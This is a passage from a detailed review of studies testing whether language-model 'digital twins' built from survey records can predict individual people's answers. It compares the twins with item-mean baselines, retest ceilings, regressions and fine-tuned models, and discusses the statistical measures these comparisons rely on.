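The twins' answers varied less than the participants' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, significantly so on 140. Nearly all the twins said their father had only completed high school. In the headline study, many participants were at the bottom of the scale (extremely unlikely to share a story), while the twins' answers clustered around the middle.

Peng and colleagues attribute this to the personal record not shifting the default answer far enough. They suggest judging future twins partly by whether their answers vary as much as people's do. That would be a poor test on its own, because random answers can vary as much as people's without predicting how any individual would answer.

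More variation could make individual predictions worse. By the formula above, the squared error is smallest when the twins' standard deviation is $r$ times the human one, or about a fifth of it at the average correlation. A forecaster who knows little about Carol should stay close to the average. Twins that vary half as much as people do may therefore vary too little to represent a population but too much to predict its members as accurately as possible. A higher correlation would reduce this conflict.

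### Whose answers the twins predict worst

Peng and colleagues calculated each twin's accuracy across all outcomes, then trained a conventional model to predict that accuracy from the participant's demographics. The twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. They were also less accurate for people at either end of the political spectrum than for moderates, and for people who attend religious services very rarely or very often. Peng and colleagues suspect that the groups with more accurate twins are better represented in the text that language models learn from.

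That is plausible, and it fits Ratto's results for whole groups. But higher accuracy doesn't mean that the model understands educated people better as individuals. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly, which matches the answers of anyone who knows the facts. They also gave many answers near the middle of the scale, which would match people without strong views. A model could therefore predict an educated moderate's answers more accurately without using any information about her.

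The empty persona could help settle this. If its answers are also closer to those of educated moderates, the gap comes from the model's default answers. If the gap appears only with full personas, the model uses some people's records better than others'. It would also help to know how consistently people in each group answer when asked again, because no twin can closely match someone whose answers change a lot.

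### Which questions the twins do better on

To compare subject areas, the researchers labelled each outcome by its content and used a regression to see which labels went with higher correlations. Correlations were higher for questions about thinking and reasoning, how people interact with technology, and personality, conflict and helping others. They were lower for political questions, positive or negative judgments of things like creative ideas, and questions with a socially desirable answer. The twins seemed more likely than people to give the desirable answer, which limits how much the twins' answers can differ from one another.

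These differences are a rough guide at best. An outcome could have several labels, and only 12 outcomes were political and only six measured personality, so a few studies can determine the result for a whole subject. The weak result for politics is surprising, since every persona includes party and ideology. But some of the political outcomes came from the study of donors who give to both parties, and neither party has an obvious position on them. The participants disapproved of these donors, while the twins were more lenient and sometimes approved of them.

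Correlations also dropped when participants saw different versions of a question. Gui and Toubia had found that language models have trouble treating a change of wording as an arbitrary choice by the experimenter. For example, a model may infer from the new wording that the situation is different, and adjust its answer in ways that people don't.

The correlation between participants' answers and those of their twins varied with the question. It was moderate when people rated their own ability to combine data with judgment, but weaker when they rated the same ability in the organization they worked for, which makes sense because the records describe the person and not the employer. Ratings of how creative an idea was showed no significant correlation. When participants read part of a book and predicted the mood of the next chapter, their predictions correlated with those of their twins.

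The privacy study illustrates the difference between predicting items and predicting people. Participants judged how far various online advertising practices violated their privacy. The twins ranked the practices in much the same order as the participants did, but there was almost no correlation between a person's score and their twin's. A company could have used the twins to learn which practices people dislike most, but not which customers mind more than others.

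Expert judgment is not a reliable substitute for such tests. The researchers asked 68 people, mainly academics, managers and students, to predict average answers in five of the studies. The actual effect of the experiment was within the margin of error of their predictions in all five studies for the human participants, but in only two for the twins.

### Other models and shorter personas

The best version of the twins used the same model at a temperature of 0, instead of the 0.7 used for the main results. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The lower setting raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752, probably because the answers varied less at random. Full personas still had a higher correlation than demographics alone, but no significant advantage in accuracy.

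Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, two versions of Google's Gemini, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the panel's answers. None was significantly better than the original GPT-4.1. All of these models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the exact scores may be out of date. But the results of Park's team with Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that a better model won't necessarily make better use of the records.

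The researchers also shortened the personas from about 128,000 characters to 13,000. For instance, the short version replaced a person's 44 answers about the Big Five traits with five scores and how each compared with other people's. The twins did about as well with these summaries on every measure. Unlike the written summaries of the German records, the scores preserve how strongly a trait applies to someone. The comparisons also show whether a 4 out of 5 is high or low relative to other people, which one person's raw answers can't show.

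### How far the results extend

The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. We would expect about half to be positive if the twins' answers had nothing to do with the people, so the twins do contain information about their people across a wide range of subjects. But we can't tell from this count whether the information is about the person or the group. The demographic twins had an average correlation of 0.145, so their correlations were probably positive for most outcomes too. The best evidence for individual prediction in this study is the increase from 0.145 to 0.197.

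Another objection is that the researchers tested only one way of building twins. They varied the model and the persona's format, but always took its content from the same questionnaires. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that no single study can cover every method, and argue that they used the most comprehensive public data available. The objection has some force, because the German records produced much higher correlations. But those records were also closer to the test questions, so the comparison doesn't show that such records would work better on new subjects.

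Interviews might reveal more than questionnaires, but answers to new questions are still hard to predict. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) reports that, in a test based on interviews with 54 people, the best model matched 68.6% of their answers about new situations, while the people themselves matched 85.7% two weeks later. The clearest comparison would be to interview the Twin-2K-500 participants and test interview-based and questionnaire-based twins on the same outcomes. Other researchers can download the existing answers and build new twins from them, but only the original team can contact the participants again, because it keeps their identities private.

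## How much of a person's answers is predictable and how much models recover

In the 19 new studies, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.197. How poor that is depends on how much of a person's answers is predictable. If Carol picks some answers on a whim, even someone who knows her very well will get those wrong. Ahn and colleagues estimated the predictable share from Twin-2K-500 questions that participants had answered twice, then measured how much of it the twins recovered.

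### The parts of an answer

An answer equals the item mean plus the person's deviation from it. Part of the deviation is stable and returns when researchers ask the same question again, while the rest is noise. The stable part also has two components. One is the person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people, whatever the question. The other is the person-by-item signal, which is the stable part of the person's answer to one particular item that the general tendency doesn't explain. If $d_{pit}$ is person $p$'s deviation on item $i$ on occasion $t$, then

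$$d_{pit} = u_p + g_{pi} + e_{pit},$$

where $u_p$ is the general tendency, $g_{pi}$ the person-by-item signal and $e_{pit}$ the noise. Cronbach's remainder $w_{pi}$ lumps the last two together, because a single answer can't separate them.

Suppose Carol answers four questions on a scale from 0 to 10, then answers them again four weeks later. The table shows how far each of her answers is from the mean answer to that question.

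| | First time | Second time | Average | Average minus general tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar subsidy | +5 | +3 | +4 | +3 |
| Road tolls | −3 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Free school meals | +2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Cheaper buses | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| All four items | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Carol's answers average 1 point above the item means, which is her general tendency. Beyond that, she is consistently 3 points more favourable to the solar subsidy and 3 points less favourable to road tolls, which is her person-by-item signal. The noise is the remaining 1-point difference between each answer and the average of her two answers to that item. If the item mean for the solar subsidy is 5, her first answer to that item is 5 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 10. From the first round alone, her +2 on school meals would have looked like an opinion about school meals, but the second round suggests it was half general tendency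 and half noise.

An average of two answers still contains some noise, so in real data Ahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to everyone's answers at once. It relies on the assumption that the noise in the first round is unrelated to the noise in the second. Whatever the two sets of deviations have in common must then be stable, and the correlation between them equals the stable share of the variance:

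$$r_{\text{retest}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

They applied this to 49 items with ordered answer scales and 2,057 participants, who had answered the second time after about four weeks. The correlation was 0.612, and the variance split as follows:

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% |
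| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The first two parts add up to 61.2%. Ahn and colleagues call this the test–retest ceiling, the largest share of the variation between people that any predictor could explain. An earlier version of their paper put it at 53.6%. With a ceiling of 61.2%, a perfect predictor of people's settled answers would correlate at about 0.78 (the square root of 0.612) with the answers they actually gave.

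The ceiling is an estimate that depends on assumptions. If Carol read a persuasive article between the two rounds and changed her mind, the change counts as noise, although someone who knew about the article might have predicted it. But participants who remembered and repeated their first answers would make opinions look more stable than they are. Neither effect is likely to be large enough to close the gap between the ceiling and the twins' performance.

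### How much the twins recover

To see which parts of people's answers the twins capture, Ahn and colleagues split the twins' predictions the same way as the human answers. They fitted a straight line between each part of the predictions and the matching part of the human answers, and calculated how much of the variation in the human part it explained. For comparison, they did the same with people's own earlier answers in place of the predictions.

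| Part | Recovered by the person's earlier answers | Recovered by the twins |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 58% | 10% |

The twins never had access to those earlier answers. They predicted fairly well whether a person tends to answer high or low, but that tendency explains only a small part of the variation in answers. They recovered a tenth of the rest of the variation, which is much larger.

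People's own earlier answers recover only 58% of a signal that is stable by definition, because those answers contain noise too. Once the general tendency is set aside, about 59% of the variation in a single answer is person-by-item signal, so 58% is close to what we would expect even if people's opinions didn't change at all. Averaging several earlier answers would recover more. The right target for a model that knew Carol's settled opinions is therefore 100% of the signal.

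Nobody has Carol's earlier answer to use as a reference when a question is new, either. A company that already knew what she thinks about the solar subsidy wouldn't need a twin to predict her answer. The 58% shows that the signal exists and that people reproduce it, but a model without the earlier answer has a much harder task.

The size of the twins' errors depended little on whose answers they were predicting. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, differences between participants accounted for about 5% of the variation in error size, and differences between items for about 10%. The studies also found that the twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, but these patterns can explain only a small part of the variation. Most of it was among answers from the same person, so Carol's twin could be close on one of her answers and far off on another.

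### The same test on four datasets

Ahn and colleagues compared models with the item-mean baseline on four datasets, because any single dataset could be unusual. Two contain answers from the Twin-2K-500 participants, one to the original test questions and the other to questions in the new studies. The third consists of four attitude questions from the American National Election Studies, for which Argyle and colleagues had released GPT-3's answers. The fourth, SocSci210, covers 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants in total. Its creators trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, called Socrates, on 170 of the experiments, and the comparison uses the other 40.

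| Dataset and model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | De-meaned R² of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 test questions, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.28% |
| Election studies, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.83% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its exact definition differs between datasets, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In every row, other people's average answer was closer to a person's answer than the model's prediction was. The de-meaned R² was between 1.8% and 10.8%. Ahn and colleagues call such models item-mean surrogates because most of their success comes from approximating the average answer to each question.

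The models don't approximate average human answers especially well. In the new studies, the model's average answer to an item missed the human average by 8.6 points on a 0–100 scale, and the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.77 across items. In SocSci210, the correlation was 0.57. Even on the correlation across each person's questions, which is higher when predictions track the item means, the item-mean baseline did better than the twins, with an average of 0.42 compared with 0.35.

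The twins' answers also varied from person to person. On the typical item in the new studies, their standard deviation was 0.63 times the human one. After correction for the twins' wrong item means, the pooled correlation between human and predicted deviations was about 0.24. Under the condition used for the earlier studies of these twins, $\hat s < 2rs$, the variation would reduce the squared error only if the twins' standard deviation were below about 0.48 times the human one. Their answers therefore varied too much for such a weak correlation. The twins have larger errors than the baseline because they get some averages wrong and because most of the differences between them don't match the differences between people.

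The item means come from other participants' answers to the same question, which none of the models had. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2026) left out such baselines for that reason in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They built personas from answers that members of a Dutch household panel gave before 2023 and scored them against the same people's later answers. Leaving out the baseline makes sense when comparing practical methods, but an accuracy of 76 is no evidence that a model is using information about Carol if a predictor with no information about her reaches 77.

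The four values of de-meaned R² can't be used to rank the models. GPT-3, the oldest and weakest of them, has the highest score because of the questions it answered. Its score was 21% for political ideology and 19% for party, but 5% for interest in politics and 0.05% for patriotism. Ideology and party were easy to predict because the prompt for each included the person's answer to the other. The choice of items matters just as much within one dataset. On the Twin-2K-500 test questions, the score was 14.3% for the 16 items with five-point scales and 0.9% for the ten items with a slider from 0 to 100.

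With better-matched questions, a model can also beat the average answer. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, had four models answer questions about artificial intelligence as up to 12,583 people of working age in the 27 countries of the European Union. They averaged five to eight answers into one score for each of three topics. One can calculate the mean squared error of guessing the overall human average for everyone from the errors, correlations and spreads they report. It is about 0.34 for general attitudes to AI, compared with 0.29 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.36 for the perceived effects of AI at work, compared with 0.33 for Claude. Claude was slightly worse than the average on the third topic, specific uses of AI in the workplace, and the other three models didn't clearly beat the average on any topic.

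Averaging several answers probably helped, because much of the noise in single answers cancels out. Claude's predictions also varied little, so its mistakes about individuals added less error. Some of its advantage may come from differences between countries in this sample. Still, the result suggests that these models' predictions are often, but not inevitably, less accurate than the item mean.

### What the record adds to demographics

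The shuffling test showed that the twins' predictions depend on whose persona the model received, but it couldn't separate the effect of the person from that of the person's demographic group. Comparing personas with different amounts of information comes closer to separating them, and Peng and colleagues had released the predictions Ahn and colleagues needed for that comparison. The table shows GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² at a temperature of 0 and at the default temperature.

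| Persona | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| Demographics only | 2.19% | 2.21% |
| Summary of psychological traits | 2.50% | 3.69% |
| Full | 4.44% | 3.05% |

At a temperature of 0, adding the full record to the demographics doubles the score, so a model given only the 14 demographic facts recovers about half of what it recovers with the full personas. This is good evidence that some of the individual signal is real. The full personas still scored clearly higher than even the summaries when people were resampled at random to estimate the uncertainty.

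The size of the gain is less certain. At the default temperature, which the earlier version of the paper used for its main result, full personas score less than 1 percentage point above demographics alone and do worse than the summaries. More randomness would explain why the full personas score lower there, but not why the summaries score higher. The 4.44% is the best result from 23 combinations of model, persona and settings. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't improve on it, and full personas with GPT-5, DeepSeek or two versions of Google's Gemini scored between 2.2% and 3.4%.

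Twins with only demographics recovered 3.1 percentage points of the variance as person-by-item signal (how a person answers particular items) and none as general tendency (whether the person answers high or low overall). Twins with full personas recovered 4.3 points of person-by-item signal and 1.6 points of general tendency. The fuller record therefore added only about 1.2 points of person-by-item signal. More than half of what it added seems to concern general tendency, although the two parts don't add up exactly to the de-meaned R².

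The person-by-item signal includes patterns that a person shares with her demographic group, which is why demographics could recover some of it in these results. A conservative may give a high answer on deportations and a low one on carbon taxes. The two cancel out in her average, so her conservatism hardly affects her general tendency and appears almost entirely as person-by-item signal. The decomposition separates stable answers from unstable ones, but the stable part still contains everything Carol shares with other conservative Republican women. To find out how much of it is unique to her, one would have to subtract the average answer of people with the same demographics from her answer on each item, then split the remainder into stable and unstable parts.

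For the new studies, Ahn and colleagues estimate that the full personas recover 9% of the person-by-item signal, close to the 10% on the original test questions. Participants answered the new questions only once, so the estimate uses the retest correlation from the original questions, 0.612. If people answered the new questions less consistently, with a retest correlation of 0.4, the same predictions would still recover only 16% of a smaller signal.

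### Good and bad results for the same twins

The two tests of the Twin-2K-500 participants' twins seem to contradict each other. Toubia and colleagues reported that the twins reached 88% of retest accuracy, and *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Marketing Science*, suggested that better ways of building twins might raise this further. Peng and colleagues then reported a weak correlation of 0.197. Together, the results could be read as showing that the twins did well on familiar questions and failed on new ones.

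Most of the difference between the two tests disappears when both are scored with the same metric. The de-meaned R² was 5.28% on the original questions and 4.44% on the new ones. Accuracy was slightly higher on the new questions, at 74.8% compared with 71.7%. The tests used different items and slightly different models, so these small differences mean little, but neither measure shows a large drop on the new questions.

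The twins seemed successful because their accuracy was compared with that of random answers and of people's own repeated answers. On the original questions, random answers scored about 59 and repeated answers 82. Predicting the mean answer to each item scored 76, which covers nearly three quarters of that gap without any information about the person, while the twins cover 60%. The twins could therefore score close to the retest and still be poor at telling people apart, which is what Peng's team measured.

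### Missing information or unused information

A twin can fail to predict Carol's answer because her record contains nothing relevant to the question, or because the model doesn't use the relevant information. To find out how much relevant information the records contain, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression for each item to predict people's deviations, using their demographics and their numerical answers to the personality, reasoning and economic questions.

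| | De-meaned R² of the twins | De-meaned R² of the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 test questions | 5.28% | 15.35% |
| New studies | 4.44% | 9.00% |

The records therefore contain two to three times as much usable information as the twins extracted, and probably more, because the regression could capture only linear relationships and couldn't use the participants' free-text answers.

But the regression was fitted to other people's answers to the target item, so it learned how the facts in a record relate to that answer. A language model has to infer this without those answers. Suppose that people who score high on need for closure, a dislike of uncertainty, tend to judge a surgeon's decision more harshly. The regression would detect this from a thousand examples, but a psychologist who had only Carol's record might not think of it. So the model may fail to use a clue because nothing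 in its prompt shows how the clue relates to the answer. The gap would probably be smaller if the prompt also included some other participants' records and their answers to the target item.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found a similar gap in the European data. They gave conventional statistical methods and language models the same facts about each person, including occupation, trust in institutions and experience of digital technology at work. Here too, the conventional methods were trained on other people's answers. Their predictions correlated with people's scores at 0.46 to 0.54, compared with 0.29 to 0.40 for the language models. The gap was widest for specific workplace uses of AI, such as monitoring staff or automated dismissal.

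Missing information also seems to be a large part of the problem. On the original test questions, the regression explained only a quarter of the ceiling. A more flexible method with more participants would probably do better, but it would have to explain four times as much to account for all of the stable signal.

The policy questions are the best evidence that relevance matters. In one Twin-2K-500 task, participants rated their own support for ten policies and then estimated the percentage of the public that supported each. The table compares these two sets of items with the other 29, mostly from experiments on judgment and choice.

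| Items | Person-by-item signal, share of variance | Recovered by earlier answers, percentage points | Recovered by the twins, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7% | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support | 33.9% | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| Other 29 items | 49.7% | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The twins recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal on people's own policy views, but less than 1% on the other 29 items. The overall figure of 10% averages these two different results. People's earlier answers recovered about half of the signal on those 29 items, so careless answering doesn't explain the twins' poor result.

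Carol's party and ideology are directly relevant to whether she supports a policy but hardly relevant to how she rates a surgeon's decision, so these results are consistent with the personas lacking the relevant information. But the policy items are also where party and ideology alone predict a lot, so part of the 13.4 points may come from knowledge of the group. The two sets of policy questions also used different scales, a five-point scale and a slider, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

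The twins were better at telling people apart on policy, but their average answer was still wrong. About 45% of the participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. A model can rank Carol above a liberal Californian in support for deportations and still underestimate both people's support.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals departed from the average. Many of the experiments had no obvious connection with the demographic and personality data in the personas. To test whether this was the reason, the researchers added a published study of what Democrats and Republicans believe the other side thinks of them, where a person's party clearly matters. Across the two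 tests, newer models and richer personas improved some of the results but did not reliably provide enough information about individuals to replace human answers, so a relevant fact in the persona may help but not be enough.

Running the regression separately on the policy questions and the judgment experiments would help show how much each explanation contributes. If the regression predicted the experiments much better than the twins did, the records would contain clues that the model didn't use. If the regression also predicted them poorly, the records probably lack those clues, and even a better model would need different facts about Carol to predict her answers.

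## Whether training on human answers brings models closer to individuals

The regression on the Twin-2K-500 records had an advantage over the twins because it learned from other people's answers to the target question. Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on new examples, can let a language model learn from such answers too. Whether this helps the model predict Carol's answers depends on which people and which questions the training data covers.

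### What fine-tuning changes

A prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. Carol's record affects the answer only while it is in the prompt, and the model interprets it using what it learned in its original training. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer a real person gave, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make those answers more probable:

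$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{p,i} \log P_\theta(z_{pi} \mid x_p, i).$$

Here $x_p$ is what the prompt contains about person $p$. A model that did this perfectly would give each answer a probability equal to its share among people with that description. If personas contain only demographics, even perfect training would therefore not help the model tell Carol from Diane.

Changing every weight is expensive, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

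$$W = W_0 + AB.$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a typical $A$ and $B$ together contain about 524,000. The trained pair is called an adapter.

Researchers can train one set of weights on many people's answers and then use it for someone new. Weights trained on one person's answers are for that person alone, and one person supplies very little data. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 to 40 answers per person. Training a separate adapter for each person would require fitting half a million numbers per weight matrix to those few answers. The model could then overfit, memorizing the answers without learning anything useful for a new question.

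Aplaud therefore starts with an adapter trained on everyone's answers and splits it into shared directions, $AB = U\Sigma V^\top$. For each person $u$, it then learns mainly a small matrix $C_u$ that changes how strongly those directions count:

$$W_u = W_0 + s\,U(\Sigma + C_u)V^\top,$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor. A small extra term captures what the shared directions miss. For an adapter of the size above, $C_u$ has 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, and Li and colleagues report that the method predicts answers at least about as well as separate adapters do. But 4,096 numbers are still far more than 40 answers, and the method relies on people differing mostly in ways that other people's answers have already revealed.

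An older approach leaves the language model unchanged and trains a smaller network on top of it. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) used a language model only to represent the wording of questions from the General Social Survey. The smaller network learned 50 numbers for each of 68,846 respondents from their answers. Kim and Lee scored the network by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.868 for answers a respondent had skipped and 0.862 for questions the survey had not asked that year, but only 0.701 for questions that never appeared in the training data.

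Part of that success came from learning which questions people tend to agree with, rather than from learning about individuals. When Kim and Lee shuffled the learned numbers among respondents, the score for questions not asked that year fell from 0.857 to 0.720, still well above 0.5.

### Learning specific annotators

The clearest test of whether models learn about groups or individuals uses annotators, people who rate texts for researchers. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict each annotator's rating of each text. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary number identifying the annotator, or both.

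When the test contained new texts but the same annotators, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made little difference. When the test contained only new annotators, demographics and numbers improved the predictions negligibly, if at all, over the text alone.

The number is useless for new people because it is arbitrary. During training, the model can link "annotator 42" to one person's habits, such as rating most emails as impolite, but it has no such link for a new annotator's number and can't infer one from the numbers it has seen.

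The failure of demographics is more surprising, since what a model learns from one person should apply to others with the same demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore compared annotators whose combination of demographic traits was unique with annotators who shared a common combination. Demographics helped mainly for annotators with unique combinations. The model had apparently used the combination as another identifying number, learning how one Hispanic woman in her early forties rated texts rather than how such women generally do.

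A detailed persona could work the same way. In the Pew data, demographics and eight earlier answers were enough to single out most respondents. If the same people appear in both the training and test data, a fine-tuned model might recognize a persona and recall that person's habits without learning how the facts in the persona relate to opinions.

Language models may still be able to learn demographic patterns. In several datasets of this kind, including three of these five, annotators' characteristics explain less than 10% of the variation in ratings, so there may have been little to learn. Political opinions also often depend more on the groups a person belongs to than ratings of tweets do.

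### Fine-tuned twins

If models learn specific people so readily, training on the Twin-2K-500 participants' own answers should make better twins. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce the participants' answers to the original questionnaire, then tested it on the 19 new studies. Toubia and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-4.1-mini on 500 personas and tested it on the original test questions. Ahn and colleagues compared both models with their untuned versions.

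| | New studies, untuned | New studies, fine-tuned | Original test questions, untuned | Original test questions, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal recovered, percentage points of variance | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between predicted and human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in the item means, on a 0–100 scale | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

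Both models got worse at predicting how a person answers particular items, and neither got better at predicting the average answer. Yet in the new studies, the spread of the twins' answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. Spread is a common measure, and used alone it would have made the training look successful.

The extra variation made the twins' errors larger. By the earlier condition, $\hat s < 2rs$, predictions with 93% of the answers' spread reduce the squared error only if their correlation with the answers across people exceeds about 0.47. The untuned twins' correlation was about 0.2, and the fine-tuned model recovered even less individual signal.

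These are only two attempts, and better training might have worked. According to Ahn and colleagues, Peng's team found that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well. Training it to reproduce answers to one questionnaire may have made it worse at handling others. Toubia's team trained their model only lightly and did not report whose answers they used.

### What training does to variation between people

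In other studies, fine-tuning made the answers vary less. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested models on the World Values Survey in twelve countries. Each persona described a person in about 60 words, including their age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values. Ziaei trained models on 15 questions and tested them on six others.

Much of the variation had disappeared before any training on survey answers. The raw Llama 3.1 70B model, trained only to continue text, gave answers with 122% of the human spread. After other developers trained it to follow instructions, the spread fell to 59%, while accuracy rose by less than 1 percentage point. The raw model kept about as much spread in Western countries as elsewhere. After instruction training, it kept 81% in Western countries and 43% in the others.

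Training a later version of this model on the survey then raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% but reduced the spread of its answers from 64% to 50% of the human spread. The trained model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread in the five Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria. It answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents when asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The average human answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never and 10 means always.

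The accuracy figures suggest that the model moved towards the typical answer. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time, and giving everyone the most common answer in their country would be right 63.2%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy falls between the two, so it could have reached that level without distinguishing between people in the same country. The country baseline is somewhat too high because Ziaei calculated it from the same answers it had to predict.

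The best predictions of individuals can vary less than the individuals' actual answers. Ziaei estimates that a set of predictions with one best prediction per person, based only on these personas, would have about 31% of the human spread. The model's spread was above that level in the Western countries and below it in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, where the model missed differences that the personas could have helped it predict.

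Ziaei also tried to restore the spread through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. One reward was the share of real people in the country who had given the same answer. This reward favours the majority answer instead of reproducing the distribution. If 60% of people agree, a model that always agrees gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that agrees 60% of the time gets 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Ziaei trained a smaller model this way, and its spread fell to 21%. Sampling words more randomly from the fine-tuned models hardly helped either.

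Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, found a more favourable effect on variation. They trained GPT-4.1 on an earlier wave of a survey of Baltimore residents and used it to predict the answers to 22 new questions. Training made the model better at ranking the questions by how much people's answers vary (the rank correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.44), but no better at ranking them by average answer (0.71 before training and 0.69 after). Neither result shows whether the model became better at predicting individuals.

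### More people and more studies

Socrates had far more training data than the fine-tuned twins, whose failure might be blamed on having too little. It was trained on 170 of the SocSci210 experiments, in two versions. One used supervised fine-tuning, and the other used preference optimization, which takes two answers to the same question and trains the model to make one more probable relative to the other. Ziaei explains that the pairs came from respondents with contrasting demographics who had answered differently, so this method directly targets differences between people.

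Ahn and colleagues scored both versions by de-meaned R² and compared them with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model without this training.

| Model | Studies used in training | Held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, supervised | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference-trained | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

On the studies used in training, both versions did much better than the untuned model. On the held-out studies, the preference-trained version was about as good as the untuned model and the supervised version was worse. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on the held-out studies than on the training studies, so the held-out studies were not simply harder. The correlation between the supervised version's item means and the human ones fell similarly, from 0.91 on the training studies to 0.50 on the held-out ones.

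Socrates isn't based on GPT-4o-mini, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training. The drop within each version of Socrates is better evidence that what it learned about differences between people was mostly limited to the experiments it was trained on.

According to Ziaei, the predictions of the SocSci210 team's best model matched the distributions of human answers in unseen studies 26% better than its base model's did. The two findings are compatible because this one concerns distributions, not individuals.

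### When other people have answered the same question

The best result for fine-tuning comes from Park and colleagues. They used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B and trained an adapter with 0.43% as many parameters as the full model. Each training prompt contained one participant's interview and survey answers, except the answers the model had to predict. They trained on four fifths of the participants, tested on the rest, and rotated the groups until every participant had been in the test group. The model therefore never trained on the people whose answers it was tested on, but it did train on other people's answers to the same questions.

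The table shows exact matches on the General Social Survey for different types of question.

| | All 150 items | Ordered scales | Two options | Unordered categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, demographics only | 62.2% | 52.7% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Untuned, interviews and survey answers | 69.0% | 57.6% | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Fine-tuned, interviews and survey answers | 75.2% | 65.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% |
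| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 72.3% | 88.4% | 86.0% |

Training raised accuracy by 6.2 points when the model had the full records. The fine-tuned model also did better than Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, which scored 72.8% with the same information but no training on the answers. On questions with unordered categories, the fine-tuned model matched people's answers almost as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

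To do this well, the model must have learned how facts about a person relate to their answers to these questions. Learning the typical answer to each question can't explain the result, because the demographics-only version could also learn typical answers, yet it did only about 3 points better than always giving the most common one. The 13-point gap between the two fine-tuned versions comes from the content of the interviews and survey answers, although this again includes more detailed demographics. The model also can't have recalled particular people, because the people in the test were new.

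A conventional method learns this too. The same study's decision trees reached 72.6% without using the interviews, 2.6 points below the fine-tuned model.

Peng's team, by contrast, had fine-tuned its twins on the same people's answers, but not on any answers to the new questions. Together, the two results suggest that answers to the target question help more than the target person's answers to other questions. The comparison is rough, though, because the studies used different questions, models and scores.

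Training didn't help Park and colleagues predict how individuals play economic games. The average error fell to 0.24 with the full records and 0.25 with demographics only, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice. This was mostly because the models had found a single answer with a smaller average error than the mean. In each game, the demographics-only version predicted the same choice for every participant, and the version with full records predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

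The same adapter reduced the typical size of the effects in five experiments from about five times the human effects to the human level. But it had been trained on other participants' responses to those experiments, and the researchers caution that this is not generalization to new studies.

### Learning which earlier answers matter

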